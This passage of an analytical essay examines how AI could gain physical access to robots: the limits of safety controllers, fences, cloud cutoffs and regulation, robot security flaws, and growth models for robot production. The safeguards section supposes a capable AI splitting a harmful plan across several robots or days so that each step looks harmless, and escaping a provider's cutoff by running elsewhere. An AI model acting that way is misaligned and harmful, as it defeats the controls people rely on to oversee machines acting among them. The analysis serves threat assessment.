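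**Local safety controllers** are separate computers that stop a machine when it breaks a fixed rule, for instance by moving too fast or entering a forbidden zone. VerWey's *Physical AI* includes a safety controller in its parts list for an industrial arm but not for a humanoid. Such a controller can stay reliable even if an intruder controls the main computer, provided the main computer can't reprogram it. But it can't determine the purpose of a movement. Picking up a bottle and pouring it out may stay within every limit on speed and force, whatever the bottle contains and wherever the liquid goes.

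Restricting a model to approved commands, as Boston Dynamics does with Spot, has the same weakness, because the model can still combine approved commands in harmful ways. Checking whole plans, as PROTEA does, should catch more of these cases. A capable AI might still spread a harmful plan over several robots or several days, so that each part looks harmless.

**Fenced cells** keep people away from industrial arms, and they work whatever the software does, as long as opening the gate cuts the arm's power. An arm behind a fence could still ruin products or damage itself. Fences can't protect people from robots that have to move among them.

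The provider of a cloud model could cut off thousands of robots at once, much as Waymo took all its driverless cars off freeways. On-board models lack this point of control. A cutoff would help against a human intruder who had rented the model, but it wouldn't work if the AI ran on computers the provider didn't control, or if the provider failed to notice the problem.

**Laws** apply to people and companies. Liability for injuries gives a maker a reason to fix flaws before anyone gets hurt, but it doesn't deter an AI that doesn't care who pays. The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires makers to protect a machine's safety controls against tampering, including deliberate attacks. This should make new machines harder for intruders to take over. But the regulation doesn't require makers to replace robots already in use, and it doesn't stop an owner from putting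 an unsuitable AI in charge.

American restrictions have focused on where machines come from. TechSpot reports that the US communications regulator banned foreign-made drones from entering the country, and that DJI therefore doesn't sell the Romo there. DroneXL (2026) says that Senator Rick Scott wants to go further and revoke the authorisations the regulator gave DJI after 23 December 2024. Such limits reduce what a foreign maker, or a government with power over it, could do through its products, but they don't address careless security in general. The flaw at SharkNinja, an American company, exposed many times more vacuums than DJI's did.

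### A flaw in one product is not control of a fleet

The broadest evidence on robot flaws comes from a database that the Robotic Hacking Community launched on 2 December 2026. Modern Robotics reports that 167 of its 255 robot-specific records, or 65%, describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without a login or user action. Only half of the 255 had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software. The group judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety.

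These figures are shares of known flaws, not of robots, so they don't measure what fraction of the world's robots an intruder could command today. One record might concern a million vacuums and another a few laboratory machines. Researchers also choose what to test. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that they concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable, so a more expensive robot may have no published flaws only because nobody has examined it.

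An intruder who wanted to control most of the world's robots would need separate flaws for many makers, and would have to use them before the makers responded. DJI and SharkNinja could fix their flaws for every owner by changing their servers. More capable AI would make such an attack easier by finding flaws faster. Modern Robotics reports that Claude found 11 of 21 known historical bugs when researchers had it search the code without hints. AI can also help makers protect their robots, but only if they use it to look for flaws and then send out the fixes.

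The security cases affecting the most robots so far have involved machines that can do the least physical work. Hundreds of thousands of vacuums responded to one researcher's signal, while the demonstration of an attack spreading between humanoids involved two robots. Intruders could therefore cause considerable harm before they could get much useful work done. An AI seems more likely to gain broad access to robots with hands through permission from owners and makers than through hacking, because permission doesn't require an undiscovered flaw, and owners and makers have a reason to grant it if the AI does useful work.

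## Growth models: how fast robots could multiply once AI can run them

Today, an AI could do varied physical work through only about 30,000 mobile robots with usable hands, even if every owner gave permission. Several researchers have estimated how fast the world could build more once AI can run robots well enough to replace manual workers. Their estimates range from a few million humanoids per year after three years to a billion per year after one year. They disagree mostly about who would run the factories (people, human-level AI or something much smarter) and how much of today's industry could switch to making robots.

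### A rush of orders at the end of 2027

Epoch AI assumes the least about AI. In its April 2026 estimate, robots become able to do most manual tasks and demand for them becomes nearly unlimited, with the rush of orders beginning at the end of 2027. Humans still design the robots and run the factories, and Epoch mostly leaves out the possibility of robots building robots.

By then, manufacturers would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. This assumes that growth slows to a doubling about every nine months, because the current pace starts from a small base, is driven by research and marketing purchases, and probably won't last. Shipments fit this estimate so far. Makers shipped about 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, or 64,000 a year, and doubling that rate every nine months gives roughly 200,000 a year by the end of 2027.

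Epoch AI then looks at how much past emergencies sped up production:

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0x | 4.65x |
| Small piloted drones, Ukraine war | 1.11x | 1.32x |
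| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0x | 1.7x |

In the cases it considers most comparable, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. Doubling every nine months is a factor of about 2.5 a year, so after three years production would be between

$$200{,}000 \times (2.5 \times 1.4)^3 \approx 9\ \text{million} \quad \text{and} \quad 200{,}000 \times (2.5 \times 2.2)^3 \approx 33\ \text{million}$$

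humanoids a year, which Epoch AI gives as roughly 10 to 30 million. Wartime governments could order car companies to build tanks, whereas robot makers would have to outbid other customers. On the other hand, a machine that can replace most manual workers might attract more money than any of these products did.

The estimate falls once Epoch AI considers factories and parts. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to its first trial cars, and even with unlimited money, the fastest possible build in China would probably take six to nine months. A new plant in most Western countries takes two years or more, although refitting an existing car plant can take as little as six months. Much of 2028 would therefore go into building capacity. The scale is manageable, since making ten million humanoids a year would need about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to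 120,000 workers.

Parts are the tighter limit, in particular reducers. A reducer is a compact set of gears that sits between a motor and a joint and trades speed for turning force, so that a small, fast motor can lift a heavy leg. The world makes about 3 million precision planetary reducers a year, and a basic humanoid needs six, which gives

$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000}{6} = 500{,}000\ \text{humanoids a year}$$

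even if no other industry got any. Another type, the cycloidal reducer, happens to set the same limit, with 2 million made a year and four needed per robot. By comparison, the current supply of servo motors would be enough for about 4.5 million humanoids, and cameras would hardly be a constraint at all.

These figures are for a robot with simple hands. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if most makers followed that example, each robot might need three times as many reducers. The same supply would then cover only about 170,000 robots a year. Epoch AI doesn't think this would slow early growth much, since warehouses and light factories can use clumsier machines. But humanoids with very dexterous hands would be scarcer than the totals suggest.

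Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, but they don't need the clean rooms that chips do, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding. Epoch AI expects reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without a rush to expand production, and says it might rise 10 to 30 times with one. It estimates that making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands.

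The "clearly achievable" range needs no wartime acceleration, because doubling every nine months from 200,000 would bring production to 3.2 million a year by the end of 2030. If production grew at a steady rate to 3 million a year, makers would build about 3 million humanoids over the three years. If it grew to 10 million, they would build about 7.5 million. Billions of people do physical work, so even the larger total would be less than one robot for every 200 of those workers. Drone production could grow sooner, since it doesn't need large dedicated factories, and Epoch AI thinks 100 to 200 million a year is achievable by the same date.

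### Could car plants make a billion robots a year?

Benjamin Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, reaches a far higher number by asking how much industry could switch to robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at roughly 1,500 kilograms each. If a humanoid weighs 80 kilograms and a converted plant turns out half as much weight in robots as it did in cars, the yearly output would be

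$$\frac{90{,}000{,}000 \times 1{,}500 \times 0.5}{80} \approx 840\ \text{million robots}$$

Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the conversion might take less than five years.

Companies would want enormous numbers of robots because the hardware would become cheap. In many industries, costs fall by around 20% each time production doubles. At that rate, ten doublings would bring a $100,000 robot down to about $11,000. If it worked nonstop for three years, the hardware would cost about 40 cents an hour.

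Todd's estimate treats a humanoid as a small car, but humanoids need different parts. Building a billion humanoids a year would take 6 billion planetary reducers, at six per robot. That is 2,000 times current output, while Epoch AI's most aggressive scenario allows for a 30-fold increase. Carmakers cut gears in huge numbers, so some could presumably learn to make reducers, but they would need new precision tools first. A reader with experience of large factories told Todd that parts supply is usually what delays production, and guessed that going from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. Todd also mentions a suggestion that batteries for a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's current lithium output.

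He says these are order-of-magnitude estimates and that the wait could be much longer. If car plants couldn't switch to making robots and production only doubled every year, it would take 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion. He guesses that help from superintelligent AI could make growth two to ten times faster than history suggests.

### Binder's economy without workers

Binder asks how fast the whole system of production could grow if AI and robots did all the work, machines produced more machines, and technology otherwise stayed as it was in 2017.

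Suppose that in one industry, $2 of buildings and machines produces $1 of output a year after paying for materials, and 10% of that stock wears out each year. Replacing it costs 20 cents, which leaves 80 cents to add to the original $2. The stock would then grow 40% a year and double in about two years.

For a whole economy, Binder applies the same idea to the US input-output tables. If $x$ lists how much each industry produces, the output has to cover

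$$x = A x + D x + g K x + c$$

where $Ax$ is the materials and services the industries use up, $Dx$ replaces worn-out equipment, $gKx$ is the new equipment needed to grow at rate $g$, and $c$ is what people consume. Binder sets $c$ to zero and finds the mix of industries with the highest possible $g$. The doubling time is then roughly $0.69/g$.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, his series on the subject, shows how each added cost slows the growth:

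| What the calculation includes | Doubling time, present working hours | Doubling time, round-the-clock shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Plus $30,000 robots and the computers to run them | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Plus construction and delivery delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Plus consumption by people | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

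Binder's main result, that a fully automated economy would double about once a year, assumes that the economy reinvests everything it makes. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of its output. There is little reason to build many more factories now because nobody would be available to staff them, but robot workers would remove that limit.

The cost of robots has little effect on how fast the economy grows. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the economy would double in 2.1 years at present working hours, because robots are a small part of the equipment involved. Robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing mix.

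To show how attractive the investment would be, Binder imagines a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour. It would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or just under six weeks of nonstop work. This assumes the robot matches the worker in every one of those hours, and it leaves out electricity, computing and repairs. A robot that did only five hours' worth of human work a day would take 200 days to pay for itself, and nearly two years if it also cost $100,000. That could still be a good investment, but it wouldn't cause the same rush to invest.

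The transition to the fast-growing economy would take several years, because the United States makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Electricity generation would expand slowly, since it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment. Binder calculates that it would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, and more people might work in factories during the boom.

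In a later part of the same series, he lets production methods change but assumes no new technology. Factories without people don't need offices, payroll departments or vehicles with driver's cabs. Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable, because a machine that lasts 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year. With these changes, his estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

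At that speed, construction delays become much more important. If machines could make new machines at a rate $r$, but each took a time $\tau$ to come into use, the actual growth rate $g$ would satisfy

$$g = r\,e^{-g\tau}$$

A half-year delay slows fast growth proportionally more, reducing a growth rate of 2 a year to about 1.1 but a rate of 0.6 only to about 0.47. Binder's faster results also assume that permits take no time and that every building goes up as quickly as the fastest so far. The four-to-eight-month figure is therefore much less reliable than the estimate of about a year.

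Binder's tables could also miss shortages, because they divide the economy into about 400 industries and measure most things in dollars. A shortage of one cheap part could stop production without showing up in them. One reader of the series argued that doubling the production of advanced chips every year would be very hard. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment needed, but he accepted that he might be missing a bottleneck inside a larger industry. Reducers could be one such bottleneck.

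### When people carry out the AI's instructions

In a 2025 note for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages: AI-directed human labour, factories run entirely by robots, and very small machines that copy themselves. They call the note rough and say they aren't very confident in its numbers.

AI-directed labour would come before robot factories because it requires only mental ability from the AI. An AI could watch and listen to workers through phones they wear, and advise each of them in real time. It could also reorganise whole factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better workers would double physical output, better organisation would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again. Together these multiply output by 12, which they round to about 10.

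Each part of this estimate is open to question. One commenter noted that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, and that many people who lost office jobs would rather live on benefits than do physical work. Without that doubling, the factor is about 6. The estimated gain from better organisation may also be too high. Davidson and Hadshar compare average firms with the best ones. Binder instead uses data in which a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than an average one, and he thinks AI could close only a third of that gap. With his figure, better workers and organisation together would multiply output by about 2.3.

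Even that increase would be very large, and it would need hardly any robots. An AI able to do all remote work could plan a building, order the materials and use workers' own phones to tell them what to do next. It could make large-scale physical changes while humanoids were still rare. People would carry out each act and could refuse, so this isn't physical access in the strict sense. Lee also doubts that workers would put up with such a job. But a shortage of robots would limit AI's influence over the physical world less than the robot counts suggest.

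Human workers directed by AI could also build robot factories faster. Epoch AI assumes ordinary management throughout its estimates, so good AI managers might shorten its timetable even before robots are skilled enough to help.

### From robot factories to very small machines

In Forethought's next stage, robots do all the work of making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar base one estimate of the speed on US manufacturers, which produce about 48 cents of value a year for every dollar of physical capital they use. That suggests machines could reproduce themselves in about two years. Better management by AI might make that two to four times faster.

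Their other method is a payback calculation like Binder's. A robot that works day and night as well as the best human workers might earn $240,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in five months if it cost $100,000. They consider this too simple because the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of a factory that will last for years. Doubling the number of robots in five months would require building new factories in weeks. After correcting for this, they estimate an initial doubling time of about a year, though they write "a few years" in one passage of the appendix.

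After that, growth would speed up as robots got cheaper to make. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar think the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. This assumption has a large effect on the dates. About 14 doublings separate the 70,000 or so humanoids made so far from a billion. At one year each, they would take 14 years. If the pace doubled after every three doublings, they would take less than six:

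$$3(1) + 3\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right) + 3\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right) + 3\left(\tfrac{1}{8}\right) + 2\left(\tfrac{1}{16}\right) = 5.75\ \text{years}$$

The last two would take about three weeks each, and nobody has ever built a factory that fast.

Davidson and Hadshar's last stage relies on smaller machines, which can copy themselves faster. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they think the number of small machines might eventually double in days or weeks. The animals show that complex things can reproduce that quickly, but they don't show that anyone could design a machine that does, or how long designing one would take.

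Energy might stop the growth earlier. A commenter pointed out that a factory powered by solar panels can't double faster than its panels can collect the energy needed to make new ones. Another replied that this holds for today's panels but isn't a law of physics, since plants such as duckweed can double in a day or two.

### Slow organisations, regulation and repairs

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. In medicine, for example, AI might speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They want researchers to look for ways to shorten such delays.

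Recent evidence from office work supports their view. Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, reports that at almost every company he hears about, a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI. The companies as a whole have struggled to benefit because nobody has worked out how to coordinate these teams with everyone else. Companies adopting robots would presumably also need safety approvals, insurance and changes to their buildings.

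Binder replies that slow adoption would only delay an industrial explosion. Nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so he considers a few extra years "a rounding error". He also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks the explosion won't happen at all, but a delay of a few years greatly affects how many robots exist soon after human-level AI arrives. If production doubles every nine months, a three-year delay cuts production at a given date to a sixteenth of what it would have been.

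New factories built for machines would avoid some of this, since they would have no staff or habits to change. The slow-adoption argument seems stronger for homes, hospitals and small businesses, where many owners would each have to decide to use robots.

Regulation could also slow robot production, but Binder doubts it would stop it altogether. If one US state banned the robots, its neighbours would get the factories. If one country held back while a rival's economy doubled every year, the rival would have four times the production after two years. He thinks some government would always give in. That may be right over decades, but not every country that allowed the robots could build them. A country without reducer makers would have to import reducers, so the few countries that make them could delay everyone else. The robots might also be concentrated in a few permissive places, which would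 give AI much less access elsewhere.

Repairs are a problem for all of these models. One reader replying to *How quickly could robots scale up?* objected that Todd had left out the cost of servicing, and described flights to Monterrey, Mexico, full of technicians going to service factory machines. Todd answered that he didn't expect maintenance to change the results much, and guessed that a car's upkeep costs less than 10% of its price each year. The reader pointed out that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, 22 times the American average. If maintenance normally costs 10% of a car's price each year and rises in proportion to mileage, it would cost about 220% at that level of use. Todd's post now allows 33% a year for maintenance.

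For a $10,000 robot, the reader's figure would mean $22,000 a year, or about $2.50 an hour, which is still far cheaper than a worker. The technicians' time is a bigger problem than the money. If half the cost paid for technicians at $50 an hour, each robot would need 220 hours of human work a year, and 10 million robots would keep over a million people busy full-time. (The split and the wage are made up, but they show the scale.)

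Maintenance and repair jobs account for about 6% of all tasks in Binder's automated economy, and he considers them especially hard to automate. If people had to do all of that work, the same workforce could support about 17 times today's production, provided enough workers retrained and moved to where the machines were. That would allow several doublings, but not 14 unless robots learned to repair one another.

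### Critics who expect faster growth

Other critics think the estimates are far too low. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note called it "systematically too slow" and saw no reason for superintelligent designers to be limited to the speed at which fruit flies reproduce. Others suspected that a superintelligence would skip large robots and go straight to very small machines. A commenter on Todd's post guessed that humanoid production would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence.

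Superintelligence is a much stronger assumption than AI that can do all remote work. It might find a much faster way to make reducers or design robots that don't need them, and wartime records can't rule that out. But the critics are guessing, and they don't explain where 6 billion reducers or their replacements would come from in a year. Those who know today's factories best tend to give longer estimates, though they have no experience with factories run by anything smarter than humans.

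### Why the dates differ

| Estimate | When the clock starts | Who runs production | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Demand jumps at the end of 2027 | People | 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by late 2030, perhaps 5 to 10 million |
| Todd, without car plants | Robots can replace manual workers | People | A billion a year after 17 years |
| Todd, with car plants | Robots can replace manual workers | People | Up to a billion a year within about five years |
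| Binder | AI and robots can do all production work | AI | Energy output doubles in about four years, then growth speeds up to one doubling a year |
| Forethought | Robots can do all physical work | AI | Number of robots doubles in about a year, and later in days or weeks |
| Commenter on Todd | Superintelligence arrives | Superintelligence | A billion a year after about one year |

All of these timelines except the commenter's guess start when robots can already replace people, and none starts when AI becomes able to do all remote work. Any wait between those two points therefore has to be added. A reader who accepts Binder's argument that AI that can do all remote work could soon run robots would add a year or two, while one who agrees with Lee might add decades.

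The number of robots that exist when human-level AI arrives depends far more on the arrival date than on the choice of growth model, because companies will have built those robots beforehand. Assuming production doubles every nine months until then, the world will have made a little over 200,000 humanoids if human-level AI arrives at the end of 2027, and about 4 million if it arrives at the end of 2030.

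These models are most useful for finding limits. Based on Epoch AI's parts count, production is very unlikely to reach tens of millions of humanoids a year within 12 months of a sudden rise in demand, as long as people run the factories and robots still need reducers. Binder's tables give good reason to think that energy, metals and the cost of robots wouldn't hold growth to today's few percent a year if machines could do all the work. Neither result shows how likely machines are to become able to do all the work.

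The models don't cover who can command the machines, but their assumptions partly answer that question. In Binder's economy and Forethought's robot factories, AI already operates the machines, so every new robot comes connected to the software that runs it, unlike most robots today. If growth came this way, AI's physical access would expand as fast as production, and the owners would have granted that access when they built the factories.
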